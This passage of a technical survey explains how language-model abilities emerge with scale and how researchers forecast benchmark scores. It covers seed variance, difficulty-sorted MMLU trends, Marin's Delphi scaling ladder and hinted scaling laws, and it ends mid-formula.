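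A single model's behaviour can change during training while its loss barely moves. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3, an open model family, on questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one test, the prompt shows sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum for which 4 is the tempting but wrong answer. The 32B model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings remained when they scored answers by the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The same models were stable on ordinary benchmarks, so the result doesn't contradict the curves for MMLU, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on a single checkpoint.

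### Repeating the same training with different seeds

Developers usually train a model once at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how much the result would vary if the training were repeated. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, with 200 or 250 seeds at every size. A seed is a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data.

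Each model learned one of two tasks. In the addition task, models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote the answers backwards and had markers to help them line up the digits, which makes addition easier for a transformer. In the counting task, models wrote out all the numbers between two given ones, with up to 30 numbers per sequence in training and 60 in the test. To pass either test, a model needs a method that works beyond the lengths in its training data.

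At many sizes, the runs' scores were bimodal, meaning they split into a high group and a low group. Models of the same size had the same design and training set, so only chance determined which group each run fell into.

As the models grew, more runs succeeded. The most common score stayed low while most runs failed, then jumped once successes outnumbered failures. The mean score rose more gradually because it depends on every run. The share of runs that scored above 20% on addition and the average score among those runs also rose more gradually. The one exception was a sudden change between two and three layers.

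### Why one run can show a jump or a steady line

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of learning a skill at the smallest of three sizes, 50% at the middle size and 80% at the largest. A run that fails scores 5% at any size. A run that succeeds scores 70% at the smallest size, 80% at the middle size and 90% at the largest. The mean score is then 18%, 42.5% and 73%, with no sudden change.

Now suppose a developer trains one model at each size. The runs are independent, since even the same seed number gives unrelated starting points in networks of different sizes. Multiplying the chances gives the probability of each possible chart:

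| Result at the three sizes | Scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest succeeds | 5%, 5%, 90% | 32% |
| The middle and largest succeed | 5%, 80%, 90% | 32% |
| All succeed | 70%, 80%, 90% | 8% |
| All fail | 5%, 5%, 5% | 8% |
| A larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds | For example 5%, 80%, 5% | 20% |

Nearly two thirds of developers would see a single large jump, and they would disagree about where it was. One in six would see a steady line. One in five would see a larger model do much worse than a smaller one and might suspect a training mistake.

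In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that performance jumped sharply across the sizes they tested in runs with seed 93, but improved almost linearly in runs with seed 205. They chose these two seeds as the most extreme of the 250, so most developers would see something in between.

### Whether scoring creates the two groups

The addition test used exact match, which magnifies small differences in skill on long answers and could itself have split the runs into groups. To check this, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its worst token. They measured the model's loss on each token, given the correct tokens before it, then took the highest loss in each answer and averaged these over the test. An ordinary average over all tokens would hide failures, because even a failed run gets most tokens right. The worst-token score is continuous, so a slight change in the model's probabilities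 produces only a slight change in the score.

Under continuous scores, the runs still formed two groups at the same sizes as under exact match. The split was clearest in addition. In counting, the failed runs were more spread out, so the groups were less tidy than they had appeared under exact match.

These results are hard to explain by scoring alone. They also don't fit very well with the original picture of emergence, in which an ability appears at a particular scale. In these experiments, each model either learns the method or doesn't, and the chance of learning it changes gradually with scale.

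### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

There was also a real threshold, since every run failed at the smallest sizes. On the addition task, highly successful runs first appeared when the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a component that picks out which earlier tokens to use.) These runs appeared suddenly as a separate high-scoring group, rather than because all the runs slowly improved. On the counting task, one-layer models never passed the longer test at any width, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on.

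Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger. Someone who trains only one model per size will therefore often put the threshold too high. For example, if a fifth of runs succeed at the smallest workable size, a single run at that size has an 80% chance of failing.

Changes in the chance that a run succeeds can even make average performance fall with scale. When Zhao and colleagues made the four-layer counting models wider, the mean score first dropped, because fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths, and then recovered. The average among successful runs improved throughout.

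### Eighty versions of a Qwen model

Training hundreds of ordinary language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two finished Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They replaced the weights in each model's final attention layer and output layer with random values, then continued training all the parameters on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They report doing this 80 times for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model.

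When practice questions made up 5% of the text, most versions of the 0.5B model scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, every version scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5B model's accuracy was consistently around that level or better with only 10% practice questions, and no group of versions scored near 0%.

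When Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the MMLU questions, the 0.5B versions trained on the 10% mixture still formed more than one group. They used Hartigan's dip test to check whether this could be chance. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the results and measures the largest gap between its cumulative curve and that of the results. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap as large as theirs would occur less than once in a thousand times. The models' ordinary training loss, by contrast, had a single peak. The weakest models also formed groups in MMLU loss that were not visible in their accuracy, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the scoring explanation.

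But this is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Guessing would earn 25%, so a score near 0% means that a model isn't giving valid answers. The two groups differ mainly in whether the versions in them learned the multiple-choice format. Using loss doesn't solve this problem, since a model that hasn't learned to reply with a letter will probably give the correct letter a low probability too. The two model sizes are also hard to compare, because the 0.5B model went through its training data twice and the 1.5B model five times.

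Format is unlikely to explain Du and colleagues' results in the same way. Their models scored 25% on MMLU before the threshold, not 0%. They also improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar question format.

Scores split more clearly in a third study, in which Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The test used sentences for which the simpler rule gives the wrong answer. In one set of experiments, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%, worse than the smaller models, because they applied the simpler rule consistently.

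### The same pattern in normal training

The reinitialised Qwen models are an artificial case, but others have since found similar behaviour in normal training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a string by copying a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

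Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct next token, a continuous score. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so the change took less than 1% of training.

Baherwani and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the network and found that several attention heads began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens at the moment of the jump. When they copied these attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that model could also do most of the task. The scoring rule couldn't have produced this improvement, because it stayed the same and only the attention patterns changed.

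Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Seeds also matter much less for most of what a language model does. *PolyPythias* (2025) found that language modelling was largely stable across ten Pythia runs at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions. That fits the single peak in training loss that Zhao and colleagues saw. It remains unknown whether a 4B model's score on a competition exam depends on its seed as these small models' skills do. Averaging over several seeds would help answer this, and the same remedy comes up in work on forecasts for the Delphi models.

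### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A continuous score can also be flat because it averages questions that behave differently. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models from families such as Llama, Pythia and Qwen. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group separately.

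They rescale the probabilities of the available options to add up to 1, then calculate the score as minus the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's probability, so higher is better. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score ignores how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

MMLU accuracy started to rise at about 3 × 10²² training operations. Below that point, scores on the hardest questions first got worse with scale and then improved. On the easiest questions, they improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average score hardly changed. Accuracy began to climb quickly at about the scale where scores on the easy questions stopped getting worse.

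In an invented example of this effect, four models of increasing size have an average probability of a correct answer of 40%, 48%, 42% and 60% on easy questions, and 20%, 12%, 18% and 40% on hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the overall averages are 30%, 30%, 30% and 50%. The first three models have the same overall average even though their averages on each type of question differ.

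Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models first learn to follow and later learn to avoid. For example, one physics question asks where heat does *not* flow from. On average, models below the threshold gave the correct option a probability of 18%, and the option that would have been right without the "not" 29%. For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which larger networks first get worse as they fit noise in their data and then improve again.

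If they are right, models still learn during the flat part of the MMLU curve, so the threshold at a loss of 2.2 doesn't mark the start of learning. Du and colleagues showed that the average probability of the correct option stayed near the guessing level of 25%, but that average doesn't mean the models were guessing on every question.

### Problems with sorting questions by difficulty

Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same models whose trends they then plotted, which could create part of the pattern. If all the models below the threshold are guessing and, by luck, tend to favour the right option on some questions, those questions will count as easy. Larger models, which played no part in the sorting, won't share that luck, so scores on the "easy" questions will fall back at the threshold and scores on the "hard" ones will rise. A cleaner test would sort the questions with one set of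 models and plot the results of another.

Some of their evidence suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They used the same procedure on three tests where scores rise steadily with scale, including HellaSwag, and didn't find the two opposite trends. But small models already have some real ability on those tests, so luck would have less influence on the sorting.

Wu and Lo's results also depended on the score. When they used accuracy, the hardest questions no longer showed a clear recovery, because the models got almost all of them wrong. When they used the probability of the correct option, without rescaling, performance never got worse with scale on an arithmetic test or on the Persian-language test Persian-QA. The overall rise also stopped looking sharp on those two tests, but it stayed sharp on MMLU. The choice of score therefore explains the sharp rise fairly well on the first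 two tests and poorly on MMLU.

### Forecasting with Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo used the opposite trends to forecast a jump from models trained with too little compute to show it. Their method, Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts the questions into easy, medium and hard. It fits one curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, extends both to larger amounts of compute and averages them. It then converts the average into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

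The method predicted the coming rise on MMLU, while a sigmoid fitted to the same small models' overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid also gave a reasonable forecast but didn't capture how the improvement sped up.

The forecasts depend heavily on which curves are fitted. Wu and Lo used a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a quadratic for hard ones, because these curves can follow the bends they had already seen. Higher-degree polynomials didn't forecast well. The fifth-degree fit also failed on MMLU when they fitted it only to results up to about 2 × 10²² training operations, instead of 3 × 10²².

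The method also used information that a real forecaster wouldn't have. Wu and Lo chose the threshold by looking at where accuracy rose, then used it to decide which models to fit and how to sort the questions. Someone who had only the smaller models wouldn't know whether or where accuracy would rise. So far the method works only for multiple-choice tests. It needs a continuous score that separates easy questions from hard ones and tracks accuracy, and Wu and Lo hadn't yet found a suitable one for tests in which models write their own answers.

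## The Delphi models: forecasting scores from smaller training runs

Wu and Lo forecast a rise they had already seen, which made it easier to choose a method that worked. A forecast is stronger evidence if researchers publish it before training the model. Marin, an open project that trains language models, did this with Delphi, a scaling ladder that Will Held and the Marin community described in May 2026. Marin predicted the loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2% using only much smaller models, but predicting its score on GSM8K is much harder.

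### One recipe from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations

*Meta Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of training runs, counts 88 runs in the Delphi suite. Of these, 81 use between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ training operations. The paper aims to predict the results of the other seven: three at 10²¹, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. All 88 use the same design, tokenizer and mixture of web text, code and mathematics.

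At each small budget, Marin trained models of several sizes with the same amount of compute, so the larger models got fewer tokens. One model with a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, or about one per parameter, compared with 25 per parameter for the largest Delphi model. Marin finds the size that gives the lowest loss at each budget, then uses the trend in those sizes to decide how big to make the next model.

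These runs also show that parameter counts can be a misleading guide to training compute. The 10²² model has 9.7 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, according to *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demonstration of it. It's less than one and a half times the size of the 6.7B model but took 33 times the compute.

Marin sets the learning rate by formula instead of tuning it separately for each run. One part of the formula multiplies the rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, so ten times as many tokens halves the rate. The optimizer keeps most of the weights at a fixed overall size, which makes weight decay, a setting that developers usually tune, unnecessary.

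A reliable recipe matters because badly chosen settings can hide the trend. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of settings at each size. With 4 or 16 settings, they couldn't estimate a usable law. With 64, they found a law that extrapolated badly, and it was accurate only with 256.

### A loss forecast published in advance

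Marin's forecast used no run larger than 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the target was 333 times as large. (Marin describes this as using 300 times less compute than the target run. That is true of the largest run in the fit, but all 81 together cost more.)

The 0.2% error was probably smaller than Marin's average. *Meta Models* gives the team's average forecast error on the seven large runs as 0.0182 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). For a loss above 2, that is a little under 1%, which is still very accurate.

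Much depends on how the curve is fitted. The usual formula comes from the Chinchilla work and treats parameters N and training tokens D separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. When *Meta Models* fitted this formula to the same 81 runs, the average error on the large ones was 0.149 nats, eight times Marin's. Correcting the formula's errors with a neural network reduced the average to 0.0093. But its error was still 0.032 at the largest budget, compared with 0.006 at 10²².

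Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, explain why such forecasts can differ so much. They fitted the formula to four published ladders, including Delphi, then looked for other values of its five constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times each ladder's largest budget. Depending on the ladder, reaching a given loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute on the most pessimistic curve as on the most optimistic one.

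The disagreement is smaller in terms of loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, 14 times the compute lowers loss by about 12%, which is still far more than 0.2%. Mlodozeniec and Frei trace part of the problem to the standard fitting procedure, which often stops short of the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still gave compute figures that differed by a factor of 75. Marin's result therefore shows that a careful forecast can work over this range, but not that every curve that fits the small models will forecast well.

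Marin has since tried to predict other runs. In May 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The model's actual loss was lower, which is a better result than predicted but still a forecasting error.

For a later run, *Meta Models* compared forecasts archived in August 2026 with 14 measurements that came in afterwards. Marin's official law was off by 0.058 nats on average. The neural network was off by 0.022, but its forecasts also used five early measurements from the run. Without them, its error was 0.079, worse than Marin's. The public run crashed after about 15% of training, so the forecasts of its final loss remain untested.

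### GSM8K scores near the floor

*Hinted Scaling Laws* reports GSM8K scores for the Delphi models on 256 of the test's problems, with five solved examples in each prompt. The models scored between 0.5% and 2% at every compute budget from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, a 333-fold range. The 10²³ model, trained with 100 times the compute of the 10²¹ model, scored 25.9%.

The largest training budgets are far apart, with only one between 10²¹ and 10²³, so a smooth rise can look like a jump. In log-odds, the score rises by 2.8 to 4.2 units from 10²¹ to 10²³, depending on where in the 0.5–2% range the 10²¹ models scored. That hundredfold increase in compute is 6.6 doublings, so the slope is 0.4 to 0.6 units per doubling. The invented sigmoid in the first section rose by 1 unit per doubling of parameters. If training text grows in proportion to model size, that is 0.5 units per doubling of compute, so Delphi's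 rise is about as steep as that smooth curve.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

The simplest forecast fits a sigmoid to the scores themselves:

Accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

C is training compute, and a and b are constants. This method forecasts GSM8K scores poorly. A sigmoid fitted to Delphi models with budgets up to 10²⁰ gave a forecast for the largest model that was 13 points too low. Adding all the models up to 10²² still left the forecast 12 points too low. A fit to only the three smallest budgets gave a forecast that was too high.

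So the score rose faster at the end than the earlier scores suggested, even on a log-odds scale. Lucky answers might explain some of this. If every model gets 1% of the problems right by luck, a model that can solve 0.1% scores 1.1%, and one that can solve 1% scores about 2%. Ability grew tenfold but the score less than doubled, so a curve fitted to such scores will be too flat.

Direct fits do better when the small models already score well above the floor. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) fitted 607 measurements of accuracy on question-answering tests with this formula:

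Accuracy = θ/(1 + e^z)

Here θ is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, and z depends on the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the amount of synthetic text in the training data. For a run with about 10²² training operations, the forecast was 64.7% and the actual score was 62.0%. The error of 2.7 points is much smaller than on GSM8K, but scores are also much easier to forecast on a test where models score 60% than on one that most of them fail.

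### From compute to a continuous score, and then to accuracy

Marin uses the probabilities that models give to answers, instead of fitting accuracy to compute. For tests on which models write their own answers, it measures how well each model predicts the text of a correct solution, in bits per byte. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole solution, divided by the solution's length in bytes. For multiple-choice tests, it uses the log-probability of each choice.

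A model can improve a lot on this measure before it solves any problems. Suppose a worked solution is 300 bytes long and a model improves from 0.6 to 0.5 bits per byte. The total falls from 180 to 150 bits, which makes the model 2³⁰, or about a billion, times more likely to write exactly that solution. The chance is still 1 in 2¹⁵⁰. The model's accuracy will be far higher, because it can reach the right answer in many different words. But it may well still be close to zero.

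The forecast then takes two steps. *Hinted Scaling Laws*, which rebuilds Marin's method, writes them as a power law from compute C to bits per byte B, and a sigmoid from B to accuracy:

B = B∞ + A × C^(−α)

Accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁B))

B∞, A, α, b₀ and b₁ are constants. Fewer bits per byte mean better predictions, so b₁ is negative. The power law gives B for the planned compute, and the sigmoid converts that B into a forecast score.

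Before Delphi, another study used two-step forecasting to predict how a 7B and a 13B model would score on eight tests, including MMLU. It based the predictions on a ladder of smaller models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the two larger models' combined compute.

Marin reports that below about 10²¹ training operations, accuracy stays near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. This supports the view that the models are making progress the scores don't show, but it doesn't establish what kind. A model can lower its bits per byte on a maths solution by getting better at ordinary English or by learning how such solutions are usually laid out. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score on MMLU improved before their loss threshold for a similarly uninteresting reason. Bits per byte could therefore improve smoothly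 even if arithmetic ability improves only past a threshold.

### Why the sigmoid needs outside models

If all the models in a ladder score close to zero, it is hard to tell from their scores where the sigmoid rises. Suppose bits per byte fall from 0.80 to 0.70 across the small models while accuracy rises from 1% to 2%, and the target model is expected to reach 0.55. The sigmoid through those two points gives a forecast of 6%. If the second score had been 3% instead of 2%, the forecast would be 14%. On a 256-problem test, the difference between 2% and 3% is only two or three problems.

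When *Hinted Scaling Laws* fitted both the power law and the sigmoid to the smaller Delphi models alone, the forecast was almost flat at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The continuous score had helped with the power law, but the sigmoid still had to be fitted to accuracies near zero.

Marin therefore fits the sigmoid to a pool of outside models, some of which do well on the test. It evaluates open models from the Qwen3, Llama and OLMo 2 families, as well as its own earlier 8B model. The pool in the rebuilt version has eleven models.

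This assumes that two models with the same bits per byte will have about the same accuracy, regardless of who trained them or on what text. Model families may still differ in how much compute they need to reach a given bits per byte. Measuring per byte instead of per token removes one obstacle to comparing families, which is that their tokenizers differ.

Differences in training text are harder to deal with. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities across changes in scale, design and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. A pool of outside models doesn't meet that condition. A developer who trained on many worked school problems might have a model that is unusually good at predicting GSM8K's style of solution, and nobody knows in advance whether its accuracy would be correspondingly higher. Marin's measure is at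 least specific to the test, so it should be a better guide than loss on general web text.

Results on harder tests give some reason for doubt. *Hinted Scaling Laws* ranked seven weak models from several families by their loss on reference solutions and compared this with their true ranking by accuracy. Ranking by loss put about 14 of the 21 pairs of models in the right order on AIME, but only about 10 on Humanity's Last Exam, which is no better than chance. These models were chosen to be almost equally weak, so this is a much stricter test than Marin's sigmoid has to pass. Still, the results suggest that loss on a written solution isn't a very precise measure of ability across families.

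The method also has a practical limitation because the pool must include models that score higher than the target is expected to, and a developer training the world's strongest model doesn't have any. It can therefore help an open project like Marin predict results that others have already reached, but it can't help a leading laboratory predict an ability that no model has yet shown.

### How a small error in the first step grows

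With the eleven outside models added, the sigmoid in the rebuilt forecast fitted well, but forecasts from the smaller budgets were still poor, now because of the power law. When *Hinted Scaling Laws* held out enough of the larger models, the power law's prediction of their bits per byte was slightly off, and the sigmoid turned this into a large error in accuracy.

The same error in predicted bits per byte changes the forecast score more where the curve is steeper. Suppose, using an invented slope, that log-odds rise by 1 unit for every 0.05 drop in bits per byte, and that a forecaster's estimate of bits per byte is 0.02 too low. A model whose true score is 1% would be forecast to score 1.5%, an error of half a point. A model whose true score is 26%, like the largest Delphi model, would be forecast to score 34%, an error of 8 points.

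The method is most accurate for models whose scores will stay at the floor and least accurate for models in the middle of the rise, which is awkward because it is meant to predict jumps.

Random variation between runs also makes forecasting harder. The original ladder had only one seed for most compute budgets, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* trained more. In one set of its own forecasts, a stronger model that can see the solution helps the Delphi models choose each token. With only the original seeds, these forecasts were off by an average of 10.2 points. Averaging over all available seeds reduced the error to 3.3 points. The extra runs took little compute because they were small, so adding seeds seems a sensible use of a forecasting budget.

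A two-step forecast can be very accurate on easier tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) predicts CORE, a combined score covering 22 tasks. It fits the loss on correct answers separately for 17 of them, converts each loss to an accuracy with that task's own sigmoid, and scales the average up to the full score. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations and left out of the fit, the forecast was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. The method needed no outside models. Averaging probably also helped, because errors on different tasks can cancel out, which can't happen with GSM8K alone.

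### How many tests follow a simple law

The successful cases may not be typical. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. The remaining tasks don't all have thresholds. Lourie and colleagues, who repeat the 39% figure in their newer paper, list several kinds of irregular behaviour reported in the literature, including scores that rise abruptly, scores that get worse with larger models, and scores that fall and then recover. They think a well-chosen metric removes only some of this irregularity.

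They also think that the tuning problems that affect loss forecasts also affect forecasts of test scores, and that each later stage of training and evaluation adds more. If so, some of the irregular 61% might look more regular in ladders with better recipes. But Delphi has such a recipe and its loss is very regular, and its GSM8K score is still hard to forecast, so careful training can't be the whole solution.

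*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the 39% result as a sign that no single type of curve suits every task. It also argues against using average loss as the only link between training and test scores, because averaging over very many tokens hides useful information. For example, two models could have the same average loss while one is better at numbers and the other at names. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network replaces a simple formula whose two or three constants a reader could check.

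Post-trained models are even harder to forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* fitted the power law for bits per byte to four released families, leaving out the largest model in each. In three families the fitted B∞ was zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict every solution with certainty. More likely, four or five models are too few to determine the constant, and post-training changes how models write solutions in ways that have little to do with size.

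Even a good substitute score eventually has to be checked against accuracy, which is difficult on the hardest tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that small models and unfinished checkpoints can have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks. Some of the most important evaluations also need human experts or long experiments, so developers can't run them many more times to find the difference.

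## Measuring models that score near zero: hints, repeated sampling and fine-tuning

Most of the smaller Delphi models score between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, which is too low to show how fast they are improving. Marin dealt with this by forecasting through a different measure. Other researchers still measure accuracy but try to get more information from it by making the questions easier, giving the models thousands of attempts, or training them briefly on the task.

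*Hinted Scaling Laws*, a November 2026 paper from a Stanford group, makes the questions easier by giving the model part of the solution to each problem. The hint level H sets how much of the solution the model sees, and H = 0 is the original test. At higher levels even very small models solve some problems, and the researchers use the trend in those scores to forecast a much larger model's score without hints.

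### Hints from a written solution or a stronger model

With truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution (the first 30% at H = 0.3), and the model has to complete the rest. Masking hides words at random throughout the solution, leaving 30% of the words visible at H = 0.3. At H = 1, both methods show everything except the final answer.

To keep a model from copying the answer, the researchers cut off the end of each solution. For GSM8K, they deleted the last line of the test's own solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, they had frontier models write ten correct solutions to each problem, then had a model rewrite each one to stop just before the final step. The answer string still appeared in 177 of the 2,360 rewritten solutions, usually as an intermediate value or part of a longer number, but only six gave the answer away.

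Logit mixing uses a stronger model, the teacher, instead of a prompt. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Logit mixing adds the teacher's scores to those of the tested model:

Mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

Suppose the tested model gives one token a logit of 3 and another a logit of 1, while the teacher gives them 0 and 4. With no hint, the first token leads by 2. At H = 0.5 the two tie at 3, and at H = 1 the second leads 5 to 3. For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its prompt, and H ran from 0 to 16. At H = 16, the teacher's logits determine nearly all the token choices.

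The methods help weak models by very different amounts. With half the words masked, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Truncation helped much less, and even when the prompt contained the entire solution, no model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored more than 12%. Logit mixing can lift any model close to the teacher's score, because the teacher's logits largely determine the output once they are given enough weight.

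### One formula for scale and hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* fits all the scores in a model family, at every size and hint level, with one formula:

Score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the parameter count for released model families. β₁ is the gain from increasing scale tenfold, and β₂ is the gain from raising H by 1. When L is 0 and A is 1, both gains are in log-odds. β₃ moves the whole curve left or right.

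The other three parameters set the curve's limits. A is the highest score the curve can reach, which in logit mixing depends on the teacher. L is the level that the S-shaped part approaches as models get weaker. F is the floor, the lowest score the formula allows. If L is below F, the score stays at F until the S-shaped part rises above F, and that crossing is the emergence point.

Because β₁ is the same at every hint level and β₂ is the same at every model size, raising H by 1 has the same effect as multiplying the scale by 10^(β₂/β₁).

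An invented example shows how this produces a forecast. Let β₁ be 2 and β₂ be 6, with limits of 0 and 100% and no separate floor:

| Training compute | No hint (H = 0) | Half hint (H = 0.5) | Full hint (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |

On a 256-problem test without hints, these models would typically solve zero, zero and two problems, which leaves the slope almost unknown. With full hints, their log-odds are −3, −1 and 1, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 2. Going from a half hint to a full one adds 3, so a full hint adds 6 compared with no hint. We can forecast a 10²³ model's score without hints from the 10²¹ model's log-odds of 1 with a full hint. Removing the hint subtracts 6 and using a hundred times the compute adds 4, which gives log-odds of −1, or a score of 27%.

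### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers tested this on twelve Delphi budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, with three seeds at every budget except the largest. They also tested released models from four families (six Qwen2.5, six Qwen3, five Qwen3.5 and five Gemma 3) on the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The 176 questions are a selective sample, because the researchers kept only those for which a frontier model could produce a correct solution.

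For each family, they fitted the formula to a few of the smallest models and forecast the unhinted score of the largest, then added the next model and repeated the forecast. The baseline was a two-parameter sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores. The median error was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without.

The best-documented case is Delphi with logit mixing. The formula used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the 10²³ model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. The baseline forecast was 13 points too low. Across nine forecasts, each using a different number of small models, errors with hints averaged 3.3 points and reached at most 6.6. The average error with only the original seeds was 10.2 points.

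Masking and truncation don't need a teacher, so the group used them for all the families and averaged their two forecasts. The average beat the baseline in 17 of 19 comparisons. On Delphi, when the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, forecasts from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation much too high, so averaging cancelled out the errors. The errors may not have opposite signs on another test.

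The researchers also already had the scores they were forecasting. They chose the formula after examining hinted and unhinted results for whole model families, including the largest models. Marin, by contrast, published its loss forecast before training its largest model.

### A weak baseline and the pairs left out

The baseline's worst forecast was based on the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It put the 32B model's AIME score at nearly 100%, but the actual score was 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

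Much of this failure came from testing the small models with too few attempts, ten at each of 60 problems. Elsewhere in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the same models got 4,096 attempts per problem and scored 0.175% and 0.665%. At those rates, they would average about one and four correct answers in 600 attempts. If the smaller model happens to get none, the best-fitting sigmoid can be almost vertical. A sigmoid fitted to the more precise scores forecasts about 20% for the 32B model, which is 8 points too high instead of 88.

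The forecast with hints also used more attempts, about 210 per problem for each model across all hint levels. If the researchers had used that many attempts on the original problems, the two models would have produced roughly 22 and 84 correct answers, enough for a reasonable estimate of the slope. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of hints with the benefit of more attempts.

The choice of test cases also favoured hints. The main results cover Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. The group put Qwen3 on AIME in an appendix, along with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and didn't run Qwen3.5 on AIME. It left a pair out of the main results if every model scored zero, because forecasting would be trivial, or if every model scored above zero. ("Zero" must mean close to the floor, since even the weakest Delphi models score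 about 0.5%.)

Qwen3, for example, starts above the floor, because its smallest model already scores 13% on AIME. The rule selects families whose small models fail and whose larger ones succeed. Hints are meant for these families, but a plain sigmoid also has its largest errors on them, so its 21-point error isn't typical of benchmarks in general.

Developers can also exclude models that score near chance when they fit a trend. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy directly to compute but dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their GSM8K forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run were off by 5.6 points on average. On Delphi, the same rule would exclude every model trained with up to 10²¹ operations.

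### Whether a smooth response to hints means smooth ability

Scores rise smoothly with the hint level, even for models that solve almost nothing alone. A control experiment in *Hinted Scaling Laws* shows why this doesn't imply that unaided ability also grows smoothly with scale.

In the control, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the correct one with probability H. A model that scores a without help then scores

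H + (1 − H) × a

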